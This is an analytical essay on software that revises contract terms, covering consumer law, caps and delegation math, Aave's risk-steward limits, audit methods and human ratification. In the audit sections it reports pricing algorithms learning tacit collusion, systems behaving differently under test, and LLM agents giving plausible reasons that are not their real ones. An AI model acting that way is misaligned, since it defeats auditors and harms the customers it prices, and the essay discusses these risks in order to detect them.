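Legal tests usually apply to one change at a time. Suppose the photo company keeps the price the same but cuts storage space by 2% each month, so that after a year the customer has lost about 22% of it. Under Article 19, she can leave without charge if a change has more than a minor negative effect, but each 2% cut may count as minor. A court could consider the cuts together, though the article doesn't require it to. Notice rules have the same weakness, because a company can send twelve valid emails, each announcing a 3% price increase, without having to state the 43% total.

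EU law also judges whether a term is unfair by the circumstances when the parties signed. This works well for a fixed clause, but if a company retrains its pricing model two years later, the system may treat customers quite differently under the same wording.

Customers' claims are harder to combine when each customer pays a different price. RWE's customers could challenge the same four increases together, but the photo company's customers would each have twelve increases of different sizes, and the neighbor would have none. A consumer association could still challenge the clause they all share, but proving that the system penalizes loyalty would require comparing many accounts. Few people would sue alone over €26. Under the UK's insurance renewal rule, which bans higher prices for loyal customers, nobody has to show that a contract term is unfair.

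Businesses have less protection. EU rules require online platforms to give business users at least 15 days' notice of changes to their standard terms. But if the terms already allow a platform to set a new price for each transaction, the new price may not count as a change in terms. The box maker could rely on the duty of good faith in the United States, or on whatever limits it negotiated. A small supplier may not have been able to negotiate any limits.

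### Is existing law enough?

One can reasonably argue that broad legal standards already cover automated revision. Crowell's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) makes this point in its title, which refers to the FTC's warning. The agency had relied on a case from before modern AI. Standards of good faith, unfairness and notice apply whether a person or software calculates the price. Software can also make enforcement easier, because a company that has stored every price can work out every refund within minutes. New rules written for today's systems might soon be out of date.

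The argument that existing law is adequate is strong for European consumers. The test in *RWE Vertrieb* comes from a case about a gas company, but it deals with an opaque pricing model better than many rules written for AI would. A company that can't explain in advance how its prices will change probably can't rely on a clause that lets it change them. Rules on attribution also seem adequate for most cases, since they stop a company from blaming its software, but it is unclear how they apply to mistakes made when LLM agents deal with each other.

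The argument is weaker for American consumers and for small businesses in both places. For them, a broad clause and proper notice can make a long series of small increases lawful, and the duty of good faith is too vague to set a clear limit. Better enforcement would not solve that problem, because there may be no breach. These consumers and businesses need a limit in the contract or a new statute that applies to the total change.

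## Which limits keep revision within what was agreed?

The parties can limit the total change in the contract themselves, but they have to choose how much to allow. A wide limit lets the software favor its owner over the other party, while a narrow one keeps it from responding when costs change. Economists call this the delegation problem, in which one party lets another decide because the other knows more, even though their preferences differ somewhat.

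### How wide should the range be?

Suppose the box maker's software sets a fuel surcharge on each box. The right surcharge is between 0 and 10 cents, depending on delivery costs that the software can access but the buyer can't. The software's target is always 1 cent above the right amount.

Measuring the surcharge on a scale from 0 to 1 simplifies the algebra. The right surcharge, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the software's target is θ + b, where b is 0.1. The buyer's loss is the square of the gap between the actual surcharge and θ, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

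If the software has complete freedom, the gap is always b and the loss is b², or 0.01. If the contract fixes the surcharge, the best fixed value is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Under a ceiling c, the software chooses θ + b until that reaches c, and chooses c whenever it would like more. The average loss is then

loss = b²(c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³) / 3

The first part comes from cases where the ceiling doesn't restrict the software's choice, and the rest from cases where it does. As c rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This is negative while c is below 1 − b and positive above it, so the best ceiling is 1 − b, where the loss equals b² − 4b³/3.

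| b | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling | Loss with complete freedom | Loss with a fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

When b reaches 0.5, the software's preferred value is never below 0.5, so it always picks the ceiling and the surcharge is effectively fixed.

If the software's target surcharge is only 1 cent too high, even the ideal ceiling of 9 cents reduces the loss by 13%. Fixing the surcharge makes the loss about eight times as large as complete freedom would. A ceiling of 5 cents is much worse than none, with a loss of about 0.046. Software with such a small error should have a wide mandate. If the target is 3 cents too high, complete freedom is worse than a fixed surcharge, and a good ceiling matters far more.

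*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits the economist Holmström with proving in 1977 that an unbroken range of permitted values works best in this setting. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which this is true more generally, and shows that they hold when the two sides want sufficiently similar things. In other cases, according to Ball and Gao, the ceiling should be the value the buyer would choose knowing only that the right value is high enough for the ceiling to matter. Here, a ceiling of 9 cents matters when the right surcharge is between 8 and 10 cents, and 9 is the average of those cases.

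In practice, the buyer won't know b. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the same model to AI agents whose bias is uncertain. As long as the possible biases are not too large, the best ceiling is

1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias)

If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the best ceiling falls from 0.9 to about 0.86. Uncertainty about the software is therefore a reason for a tighter limit. Laussel and Long (2019) found, in a model of voters and politicians, that uncertainty about the world is a reason for a looser one. The voters in that model also don't know which policy the politician prefers, and they do best by setting both a floor and a ceiling.

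These models cover a single decision by someone who already knows the right value. But the ceiling limits the surcharge's level rather than the size of each change, so the theory supports a total cap, which would work equally well after a hundred revisions. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) applies this theory to trade agreements in which a government promises not to raise a tariff above an agreed maximum but may choose any lower one.

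### Why a step cap is not enough

Many systems limit only the size of each revision and the time between revisions, so small revisions can still add up to a large change. With a 5% cap and a minimum delay of three days, a system could make 121 revisions in a year. A $1 price would rise to about $366 if every revision were a 5% increase (1.05^121 ≈ 366), and fall to about a fifth of a cent if every revision were a 5% cut.

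A single cap on the size of each revision can't both prevent long-term drift and allow a quick response. To keep the total rise below 10% a year, each revision could be no larger than 0.08%. The price could then barely respond to a sudden jump in costs, which would make the software useless.

Steps of a fixed amount do less damage than percentage steps because they don't compound. If the software could add 5 cents every three days, the $1 price would reach about $7 after a year, not $366.

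A longer minimum delay between revisions allows fewer steps and gives the other side more time to notice one change before the next. Cutting the delay from three days to 36 hours doubles the number of 5% steps, which roughly squares the possible increase, from about 370-fold to about 140,000-fold. A minimum delay also slows the correction of bad revisions, but the parties can avoid this by letting either of them restore the previous value immediately.

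The table compares the options for the box contract, assuming that the buyer's system always takes the lowest price it can.

| Limit on the $1 price | Price after a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% step cap, revised monthly | 78 cents | Small cuts compound |
| 2% step cap, revised every three months | 92 cents | Cuts still compound, but more slowly |
| Total cap of 5% | 95 cents | The original price may become out of date |
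| Price follows a paper index that has fallen 4% | 96 cents | The index may not match the box maker's costs |
| Increases only | $1.00 | The buyer gains nothing when costs fall |

A total cap works only if its starting point stays fixed. If the parties measure the 5% from the price at each annual renewal, the price can fall to 77 cents after five years. A cap on the price alone also lets other terms, such as the payment deadline, change without limit. For terms they can price, the parties could convert every change into cents per box and cap the sum.

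An outside index solves the problem of an outdated starting point. Suppose the software may set any price within 2% of the index price. The box maker can then lose at most 2% against the index, because the limit is measured from the index rather than the last price. If paper doubles in price, the permitted range rises too. But whoever can choose or replace the index controls the price, so the choice of index needs as much protection as the price itself.

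### Limits that work in one direction

One-way limits let a term move only toward safety, but a change that is safe for one party can be dangerous for another. *Risk Steward Phase 2*, an early plan by Chaos Labs and Gauntlet for the blockchain lending service Aave, recommended making it quick and easy to reduce the lender's risk, but requiring a vote to increase it. People could borrow up to a set share of their collateral's value, and advisers could lower that share by any amount at any time. This limits new borrowing without forcing anyone to sell.

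Another post in the same thread suggested letting advisers cut the liquidation threshold by up to 1 percentage point, but never raise it. The threshold is the fraction of the collateral that counts toward a loan's health factor. A cut from 80% to 79% would lower a health factor of 1.01 to 0.997, and anyone could then liquidate the loan. The cut protects depositors at the borrower's expense. Chaos Labs and Gauntlet acknowledged the risk to borrowers and left the threshold out of their main recommendation.

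A one-way limit can also make the stronger party less generous. A buyer that can raise the box price but never lower it again may refuse a temporary increase when paper is scarce. A better limit would let the price rise and then fall back to the original dollar, but no lower.

### Aave's actual limits

Aave calls the advisers with these powers risk stewards. They can change loan terms without a vote, but code on the blockchain rejects any change that is too large or too soon. Token holders approved the current system in November 2024, in a vote on BGD Labs' *Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* (2024). The limits had grown by early 2026, according to *Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal to reorganize the system. Later that year, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026) proposed halving some of the delays. The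 table shows the main limits on manual changes.

| Term | Largest step, November 2024 | Largest step, early 2026 | Minimum delay, current → proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on total deposits and loans | 100% of current cap | 100% of current cap | 72 → 36 hours |
| Base interest rate | 0.5 points | 1 point | 72 → 36 hours |
| slope2 (the rise in the rate above the kink) | 5 points | 20 points | 72 → 36 hours |
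| Kink | 3 points | 3 points | 72 → 36 hours |
| Liquidation threshold | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 72 hours, no change |
| Price ceiling for staked tokens | 5% of current value | 5% of current value | 72 hours, no change |

The limit of one 5% step every three days is a real one, but all of these limits cap individual steps, and none limits where a term may end up. Ten maximum steps in a month could lower the liquidation threshold by 5 percentage points. If it fell from 80% to 75%, a health factor of 1.05 would drop to 0.98.

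The caps on deposits and loans show how quickly large permitted increases compound. Aave's documentation describes an earlier version in which these caps could rise by 50% every five days, or about 11-fold in 30 days. Over the same 30 days, doubling every three days allows a 1,024-fold rise, and doubling every 36 hours allows a rise of about a million-fold. The limit on each increase would not prevent such rises, but nobody would have a reason to go that far, since a deposit cap has no effect once it exceeds what people want to deposit.

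Software has had separate limits from people. The 2024 pilot let Chaos Labs' program make the same 5-point change to slope2 as a person could, but after one day instead of three. By February 2026, the program's limit was 4 points every eight hours. Each step is smaller than the 20 points allowed to people, but the steps can add up to 36 points in three days. Comparing the step caps without the delays would therefore mislead readers about which process had more freedom.

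### How the limits loosened

The November 2024 proposal described its limits as deliberately tight, to "not deposit too much trust to start with". Starting with tight limits and relaxing them after a good record is sensible. By early 2026, the largest allowed change in slope2 had quadrupled and the limit on the liquidation threshold had doubled.

Aave issues GHO, a token it tries to keep at $1. In July 2023, *GHO Steward* (Aave Labs, 2023) proposed letting two risk firms change the interest rate for borrowing GHO by half a percentage point every five days. Their power would expire after 60 days unless token holders renewed it, which would cap the total change they could make without renewal.

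The Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), a group active in Aave's votes, called this too conservative. It pointed out that the fee on DAI, a similar token, had once moved between 0.5% and 20% within a few weeks. At half a point every five days, a rise from 0.5% to 20% would take more than six months. Aave Labs then put a 1-point step and a 90-day lifespan to a vote, but GHO's technical documentation describes a contract with the original half-point step and 60-day lifespan.

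*GHO Stewards + Borrow Rate Update* (karpatkey_TokenLogic, ACI and Chaos Labs, March 2024) proposed much looser limits. It would raise the largest step from 0.5 to 5 percentage points, cut the minimum delay to two days, and raise the ceiling on the rate from 9.5% to 25%. The same rise from 0.5% to 20% would take six days. The proposal would also remove a tie to an outside price, under which the stewards could change the rate only if GHO's average price over a month was below $0.995 or above $1.005.

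The proposers cited fast-rising rates elsewhere. GHO cost 7.48% to borrow, and people could profit by borrowing it and investing at a higher rate elsewhere. Token holders approved the change with about 519,500 votes in favor and fewer than two against.

The next proposal was to remove the 25% ceiling altogether. *GHO Risk Stewards Update and GHO CCIP Integration Upgrade*, by chvax.eth, lists this among the changes in Aave's proposal 236, from January 2025. The forum thread *Technical maintenance proposals* argued that the ceiling had made sense when it applied only to GHO on Ethereum but was unnecessary for versions on other blockchains, and that the stewards already faced other limits. LlamaRisk's 2026 list of limits includes no ceiling on any interest rate.

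The argument that the other limits were enough is weak, because they restricted each step and not the total. At the 2024 pace of 5 points every two days, the rate could rise from 25% to 100% in a month. A higher ceiling for the other blockchains would have addressed the first concern while keeping a cap on the total.

There is no sign that the stewards have abused this freedom. In August 2026, *GHO Borrow Rate and Aave Savings Rate Update* (TokenLogic, 2026) announced a rise from 3.75% to 4.25% in two quarter-point steps. This is reassuring about the people involved, but a total cap is meant to limit the damage if a person or a program makes a bad decision. At these rates, a 25% ceiling would not have restricted the stewards.

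### When a tight limit does harm

ACI's example of DAI shows that tight limits have drawbacks too. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, a total cap of 10% would have let buyers raise the price from about 40 points to 44 at most. The seller's cost was 80, so all the deals that buyers rescued by raising the price would have collapsed.

LlamaRisk proposed shortening the delays because of a milder version of this problem. As a precaution, it had lowered the caps on deposits and loans to close to the amounts people were using. When demand for a sound token suddenly grew, usage soon reached the cap, and LlamaRisk had to wait out the 72-hour delay, which was also a safety measure, before it could raise the cap again.

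The proposal would keep the 72-hour delay for collateral terms, because they have a larger effect on existing loans. This is a good distinction, since a borrower loses little if somebody else can deposit more tokens. LlamaRisk also argued that shorter delays would not weaken any limit on the size of a change. Each change would still be limited, but the total could grow faster because twice as many changes would fit into the same period. The only reply on the forum supported the plan, and the thread closed with no vote recorded.

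Limits can also backfire when they apply to only one of two linked terms, as in Aave's wrongful liquidations in March 2026. The system should either change both terms in full or change neither.

A cap can also affect what people tell their own agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that if a cap stops an agent from doing what is best for its user, the cap either puts the best outcome out of reach or gives the user a reason to misreport what they want.

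Emergencies need an exception, but it can be narrow. *Manual Risk Agents* proposed a one-day wait before any manual change took effect, but also proposed letting an elected emergency committee immediately cut the caps on deposits and loans to almost zero. This stops new business without harming existing loans. A similar clause in the box contract could let either side suspend automatic revisions immediately but keep the current price. An emergency power to set a new price would be much more dangerous, because whoever held it would have a reason to declare emergencies.

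For changes that are large but not urgent, the contract can leave the decision to people instead of letting the software act or forbidding the change. The software can stop revising a term when it reaches its total cap, and people may need a waiting period to consider any further change.

### Who may change the limits?

A limit offers little protection if the party it restrains can change it. Aave handles this well on paper, since under *GHO Steward v2 Upgrade* only its token holders can set the maximum changes to GHO's interest rate. Venus, another lending service, has the same rule for its step sizes and delays, according to *Risk Stewards*, a proposal on its forum.

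The people who work under Aave's limits have also proposed most of the changes to them. Chaos Labs recommended the 2024 limits on its own powers. ACI, Chaos Labs and TokenLogic were GHO stewards when they proposed loosening the stewards' rules. LlamaRisk, one of the two signers who must wait out the delays, wants to halve them. It makes sense for these firms to propose changes, since they know best where the limits cause trouble. But they notice every useful change that a limit blocks, while nobody sees the harm it prevents. Voting has done little to correct this imbalance. The November 2024 limits passed with about 823,000 votes in favor and 0.01 votes against.

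Aave's procedure also makes some of these changes look minor. Its current governance rules let "technical maintenance" skip a preliminary vote, which shortens the process by four days. The removal of the only ceiling on an interest rate was listed as technical maintenance, alongside a missing function in another contract. Borrowers who hold no Aave tokens cannot vote on any of these changes.

An ordinary commercial contract usually has weaker protection. If the buyer's managers write the limits into their own software's mandate, they can change a 5% total cap to 10% without telling the box maker. The limits should therefore be in the contract itself, and both parties should have to agree to any change to them.

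An expiry date also helps. Under the original GHO plan, the stewards' power would have ended unless token holders renewed it, so the stewards would have had to make the case for keeping it. ACI objected that frequent renewals would burden voters, which is a fair objection to renewal every 60 days but not to renewal every year. Each loosening of the limits could also come with a later review. Areta, in *Areta Delegate Platform*, supported the looser GHO limits in 2024 but asked for a later assessment of Aave's performance against its competitors.

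### What should be out of reach?

The delegation model gives a rough test for whether a term should be open to revision. A ceiling is useful only if the right value varies by more than twice the software's bias. If the software is biased toward a surcharge 1 cent too high, and the right surcharge never varies by more than 2 cents, the best ceiling leaves the software no choice, so the parties may as well fix the surcharge. Revising a term whose right value hardly changes brings little benefit and still carries the risks of revision.

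By that test, and given how the earlier cases went wrong, the following should be beyond the revising system's reach:

- The limits themselves, including the original values from which the parties measure a total cap.
- The choice of index or other data source. *Aave Risk Framework*, a proposed standard for the tokens Aave accepts, similarly asks issuers to build in a delay before they change a price source or upgrade their contracts.
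- The rule by which a change takes effect. If the software could decide that silence means consent, it could get around every other limit.
- The right to leave, the notice period and the procedure for disputes, because the weaker party relies on these when a revision goes wrong.
- Any price that repays an investment made for this one customer, until the investor has recovered the cost.
- Any term that can end the agreement or take someone's property at once, such as a liquidation threshold. A person can't object in time to a loss that happens within seconds.

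In the box contract, this would let the software change only the ordinary price, the delivery charge and the order size. Once a month, it could set the price within 2% of a paper index, as long as the price stayed between 90 cents and $1.10. If rising paper costs put the index price at $1.30, the software would stop at $1.10 and the two managers would have to talk.

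## What can an audit detect?

Limits stop large changes, but software can still favor its owner within them. If the box contract lets the buyer's system set any price within 2% of a paper index, the system can choose 2% below the index every month without breaking a rule. An audit, which is a check by someone who doesn't run the system, may reveal this pattern. How much it finds depends mainly on what the auditor can see.

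### Four kinds of audit

| What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The revised terms only | Broken limits and large drift from the original | Why a term changed, and whether others got better terms |
| The data and reasons behind each change | Wrong inputs and reasons that don't fit the facts | Real motives, if the stated reason is only plausible |
| The system itself, for testing | Responses to cases that have not happened yet | Behavior that appears only in real use |
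| Outcomes from many agreements | Small average biases and unequal treatment of groups | The cause of a difference, and harm to one unusual party |

Anyone can audit the revised terms in Aave's public record, but not the software that generates them. LlamaRisk wrote in its *Post-Mortem* on the March liquidations, "We can observe what lands onchain, but we cannot audit what generates it."

A log of the data and reasons behind each change could have shown whether a person or the program chose the lower slope2 during Aave's February shortage. An LLM agent can write a reason for every revision, but even a convincing reason may not be why it made the change. If the agent writes that it cut the box price because paper became cheaper, the auditor can at least check the price of paper that day.

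Trail of Bits' *Chainlink LlamaRisk LlamaGuard NAV CRE* (2026) describes a one-week security review of LlamaRisk's pricing tool. The reviewers found three issues. The most serious, which they rated low severity, was a missing check that let unauthorized markets use the tool's data. A review like this looks for ways to break or misuse the code. It doesn't establish whether the prices are fair to borrowers, so a system that revises agreements may pass a security audit and still be biased.

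### How many revisions does it take?

Suppose the box maker suspects that the buyer's system is biased and has only its own contract to go on. Each month it compares the actual change in its price with its best estimate of what a neutral system would have done. The estimate is rough, so the differences vary, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, they run 1 point against the box maker. The number of revisions it needs is

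n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 1)² = 784

The 10 is the variation and the 1 is the bias. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size if it exists. With one revision a month, the box maker would need 65 years.

After one year, an audit would have about a 6% chance of detecting a bias that lowers the price by 1% every month, barely higher than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no bias. Yet if each revision starts from the last price, that bias lowers the price by about 11% over the year.

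Larger biases are much easier to find, because the number of revisions needed to detect a bias falls with the square of its size. A bias of 2 points takes 196 revisions to detect, and one of 5 points takes a little over 30.

The box maker can also reduce the variation by using a better benchmark. If the contract ties the price to an index of paper prices, and the actual price normally stays within a point or so of the index, fewer than a dozen revisions could reveal a 1-point bias. An index therefore lets one party audit its own contract, and also limits what the software can do.

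### What pooling adds

A trade association with 784 members could collect as many revisions in one month as a single box maker would see in 65 years, but they would be as informative only if they were independent. If paper becomes cheaper, every member's price may fall at once. Even if such shared movements account for just 5% of the variation, the 784 revisions contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

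The association can avoid this problem by comparing members with each other in the same month, since a change in paper prices affects them all. To find a 1-point difference between long-standing and new suppliers, it would need about 1,568 revisions from each group. It would also have to allow for legitimate differences between the groups, such as order size.

Regulators can get far more data because they can demand it. For the FCA's evaluation of the UK insurance renewal rule, Chan and colleagues used more than 19 million policy records. The insurers that supplied them held about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market. The FCA specified a standard format and sent problems back to the firms to correct. Even so, only about half of the motor records from before the rule included the insurer's expected claims cost. Without that figure, an auditor can't easily tell whether a high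 price reflects overcharging or a riskier customer.

Unions and customer groups usually can't force a firm to hand over everyone's records, but their members may be able to request their own and combine them, as Uber drivers did. Members who volunteer may not be typical, though. Averages can also hide a bias that helps half the parties and hurts the other half, unless the auditor knows which groups to compare.

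A difference found in an audit does not prove a breach. Chan and colleagues report that FCA supervisors investigated insurers whose figures suggested that loyal customers were paying more. The supervisors generally either attributed breaches to technical pricing errors or accepted the insurer's explanation.

### Tests that need fewer cases

An auditor who can see the contract, the limits or the system can run tests in which a single result may be enough.

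Comparing the current text with the original shows the full loss from slow changes, such as the box contract's monthly 2% cuts or the furniture maker's gradually weakened right to refuse a substitute fabric. Comparing each version only with the previous one hides this loss, but an auditor still needs that comparison to see when a sudden error appeared. Either party can make both comparisons without access to the software.

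An auditor can swap identities or roles by giving the system the same case twice and changing only one fact about the party, such as how long it has been a customer or how it answered earlier offers. If the terms change, the system is using that fact. Because everything else is identical, the auditor doesn't need hundreds of cases to average out other differences. An LLM may give different answers to the same question, however, so the auditor needs to run each version several times.

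The auditor can also test the system on the reverse situation. If a 5% fall in paper prices leads the buyer's system to cut the box price, a 5% rise should lead it to offer an increase. A system that responds only to falls is biased, even if each cut is justified.

Swap tests can miss indirect clues. An auditor may remove a customer's nine years of loyalty from the record but leave an old account number that reveals it. Some differences in treatment are legitimate, since a careful driver should pay less than a reckless one. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which facts the system may use.

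An auditor can test a revision before it takes effect by applying it to a copy of the agreement and calculating what each party would owe. A single test invoice would have exposed the conflict between the box contract's new payment deadline and its old interest clause.

An auditor can work out the worst revision the limits allow without seeing any code or predicting what the software is likely to do. Suppose the system can set the size of each order anywhere from 500 to 5,000 boxes, and each order costs the box maker $60 to set up. Setup then costs 1.2 cents a box for the largest order and 12 cents a box for the smallest. Switching from the largest order to the smallest would cost the box maker 10.8 cents a box, which is more than it would lose if the price were cut from $1.00 to 90 cents.

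### LlamaRisk's proposals for Aave

LlamaRisk argued that a simulation would have caught the error behind the wrongful liquidations in March. It wanted every program with power over Aave's prices to simulate each update.

LlamaRisk also proposed that before token holders give any program power over a term, an independent, public review should examine the worst revision the program would be allowed to make. It believed such a review would have revealed the mismatched reference date and rate behind the March failure. It wanted a similar review of the programs already running, which it said could be useful even without their code.

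For the parts that a firm wants to keep secret, LlamaRisk suggested a private review of the firm's tests. The reviewer could see how thoroughly the firm had tested its software without requiring it to publish its methods. LlamaRisk also asked for the joint signing role that it now shares with Aave Labs.

LlamaRisk's replacement system keeps its settings in a public register. LlamaRisk says in its contract renewal proposal that an identifier links each update to the process that produced it. If the formula is also public, an outsider can repeat the calculation, but can't tell from the register whether the settings were sensible. The code would be less open than the settings, since LlamaRisk promised access to it only for Aave Labs and "trusted partners".

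These proposals would make Aave's revisions easier to audit, but LlamaRisk, which used to review another firm's risk decisions, now recommends the changes itself. When a forum member asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed, LlamaRisk replied that it makes the recommendations and Aave Labs reviews the technical and security side. LlamaRisk did not describe a way to resolve disagreements, and the arrangement includes no second risk firm to challenge its judgment.

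### Auditing prices for signs of collusion

Comparing a renewal price with rival quotes protects an insurance customer only if the rivals compete. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This behavior is hard to challenge because illegal collusion under American law generally requires evidence of an agreement, not just high prices.

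Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither the source code nor evidence of communication. It measures the seller's "regret", which is the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices. Suppose a seller chooses among three prices:

| Price | Units sold | Profit if each unit costs €4 | Profit if each unit costs €8 |
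|---|---|---|---|
| €8 | 90 | €360 | €0 |
| €9 | 80 | €400 | €80 |
| €10 | 50 | €300 | €100 |

If a unit costs €4 and the seller charges €10, the seller's regret is €100, the extra profit it would have earned at €9. A seller that was competing would cut its price, so one that keeps charging €10 may be relying on its rivals to keep their prices high too.

The audit applies this test separately to each price the seller used. Over T rounds of selling,

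regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [profit at σ(p) − profit at p]

Here p is the price charged, and σ is a rule such as "whenever the price was €10, charge €9 instead". A hotel can charge more on weekdays and still pass if each price was close to the best one for the days the hotel used it.

A weaker test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that this isn't enough by constructing a market in which both sellers pass the test while keeping prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds.

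The auditor needs some variation in prices to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The original method required the seller's program to give every possible price at least a small chance of being picked in every round, and to log the probability of each price, the price it picked and the resulting sales. The 2025 version lets sellers avoid some prices, but the auditor then makes the assumption least favorable to the seller. If the seller in the table never tried €9, the auditor would know only that sales at that price should fall between 50 and 90. It would assume 90, which raises the regret from €100 to €150.

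The method has several other requirements and limits:

- The auditor needs a reasonable idea of the seller's costs. A seller passes if any plausible cost makes its regret low, and at a cost of €8, the €10 price in the table is the most profitable. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers with high prices failed when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range of costs but passed when the range extended far above the true cost.
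- The seller must be trying to maximize profit. A badly designed pricing program can fail the audit without colluding.
- The auditor needs a lot of data. The method suits online markets with frequent sales much better than a contract that changes once a month.
- The result applies only to what the software did during the audit period. If a seller tossed a coin to decide whether to run a colluding program, and the coin came up against it, the seller would pass.

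For revised agreements, the method has a more basic weakness, because Hartline and colleagues deliberately treat profit maximization as acceptable. An insurer that charges a loyal customer more because she is unlikely to leave maximizes its profit, so it could have almost no regret. The audit can help find firms that have stopped competing, but it won't detect one that competes for new customers and overcharges existing ones. A swap test or a comparison of new and renewing customers would be better for detecting such overcharging.

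Two features of the method would still be useful in a box maker's contract, even without the rest of the method. The software records evidence while it runs, and gaps in the record count against the firm that runs it.

### Trade secrets and behavior under test

Firms have reasons to resist code inspections. Hartline and colleagues point out that reading source code requires expensive experts and can expose trade secrets. It may also reveal little, since a neural network's code doesn't show how the trained system will behave.

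Testing the system with invented cases avoids some of these problems, but nobody can test every combination of market conditions. A system can also behave differently under test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A revising system might behave differently under test without being designed to, if the test cases look unlike its usual data.

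An auditor can replay real cases to check whether the system supplied for testing is the one the firm uses. The auditor runs the inputs from last month's revisions through the supplied system and compares the resulting terms with those customers received. If they differ, the firm may have supplied a different version or left out some data. This check works only if the firm keeps the inputs and the version of the software it used, so the contract should require it to keep both.

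### The burden of reporting

Regular reporting also costs money, and the UK has recently required less of it. When the insurance renewal rule took effect in January 2022, firms had to complete six pricing returns. A senior manager had to confirm each year that the firm was complying and did not discriminate against long-standing customers. The FCA's *Quarterly consultation paper No. 50* (2025) cites an earlier estimate, based on information from firms, that the returns would cost £21.5 million a year.

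The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the yearly confirmation from 1 August 2025. When it proposed the change, the FCA said the confirmation was no longer essential and that there were more proportionate ways to hold senior managers accountable.

The FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) then deleted three of the six returns from 1 April 2026. One contained year-end figures for the main home and motor products. The other two covered closed books, groups of policies that a firm no longer sells to new customers. Counting only firms that had submitted data in 2024, the FCA expected the change to save the industry about £650,000 a year, roughly 3% of the original cost estimate for the full set. The deleted returns were therefore probably a small part of the burden.

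The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 139* (2026) reports that all ten organizations that responded on this point supported the deletion, and that some asked why the FCA was not removing the whole set. The seven that agreed to be named included trade bodies for insurers and brokers but no consumer organization. The FCA said it would consider the remaining returns in later reviews. Its *Simplifying the insurance rules* notes that further rules on pricing reports followed in the summer.

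More data would not necessarily improve audits. The FCA still publishes figures on the value of insurance products, such as how often insurers accept claims. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that acceptance rates for home insurance were relatively low in the figures for 2025, but that the FCA was not sure the rates were completely accurate.

The FCA probably lost little by ending the yearly confirmation, which was a promise rather than evidence. It can still demand detailed records, as it did for the 2025 evaluation. Losing separate figures on closed books is more worrying. A closed book has no new customers, so an audit can't reveal an overcharge by comparing existing customers' prices with lower prices for new ones. An occasional large study could examine these policies, but it might come too late for many policyholders. The FCA published its evaluation three and a half years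 after the renewal rule began.

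## When does human approval protect the parties?

Audits often find bad revisions months after they take effect. Ratification, or approval by the people a revision binds, can stop a bad revision before it takes effect or soon afterward. How well this works depends on how much attention those people can spare and what happens if they do nothing.

### Five forms of ratification

If the buyer's system proposes cutting the price of a box from 98 cents to 96, the contract could handle the proposal in several ways.

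| Form | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | Both parties approve the cut | The price stays at 98 cents |
| Approval above a threshold | Both parties approve any cut larger than, say, 5% | This cut takes effect, but a larger one would not |
| Veto window | Anyone who objects does so within, say, ten days | The cut takes effect |
| Periodic renewal | Both parties renew the system's whole mandate once a year | Cuts take effect until the mandate expires, then stop |
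| Right to leave on the old terms | A box maker that dislikes the cut gives notice and fills its last orders at 98 cents | The cut takes effect |

If the box maker never opens the email, requiring its approval for each change protects it, while a veto window costs it 2 cents a box because its silence counts as consent. A firm that writes the contract will usually prefer a rule under which the other party's silence helps it, and German courts distrust silence as consent for much the same reason. But requiring approval also blocks good revisions, such as a price increase that would rescue the box maker, if the buyer's manager doesn't open the email.

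With annual renewal, the parties need to review the agreement only once a year, when twelve cuts of 2% appear as a single cut of 22%. But renewal can still become routine. The Ethereum Name Service, a registry of readable names for blockchain addresses, is run by a group whose security council can cancel its decisions. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council* records that this power would have expired in July 2026. Token holders renewed it for two years and approved a new contract that makes later renewals easier by requiring one vote instead of a fresh installation.

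### Do people read the notices?

In *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal*, Adams, Baker and colleagues (2015) ran trials with 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers in the UK. The policies renewed automatically, so a customer who did nothing accepted the new price. They randomly varied the renewal notices to see which prompted customers to switch insurer or negotiate.

Printing last year's premium next to the new one helped most, raising the share of home insurance customers who switched or negotiated by 3.2 percentage points, and by 4.7 points among those facing the largest increases. The share who did so without last year's premium on the notice is confidential, but Adams and colleagues describe the 3.2 points as a rise of 11% to 18%, which implies a share between about 18% and 29%. Most customers therefore did neither, even with the better notice.

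The same line had no measurable effect on switching or negotiating at the motor insurers, where average increases were 0% and 5%. Simpler wording, leaflets and reminders had little or no effect where the researchers tested them. In a survey, more than a quarter of customers did not remember getting the notice or had not read it. Some who read it may have been content with their price, but home insurance customers who didn't shop around tended to underestimate how much they would save and overestimate how long it would take.

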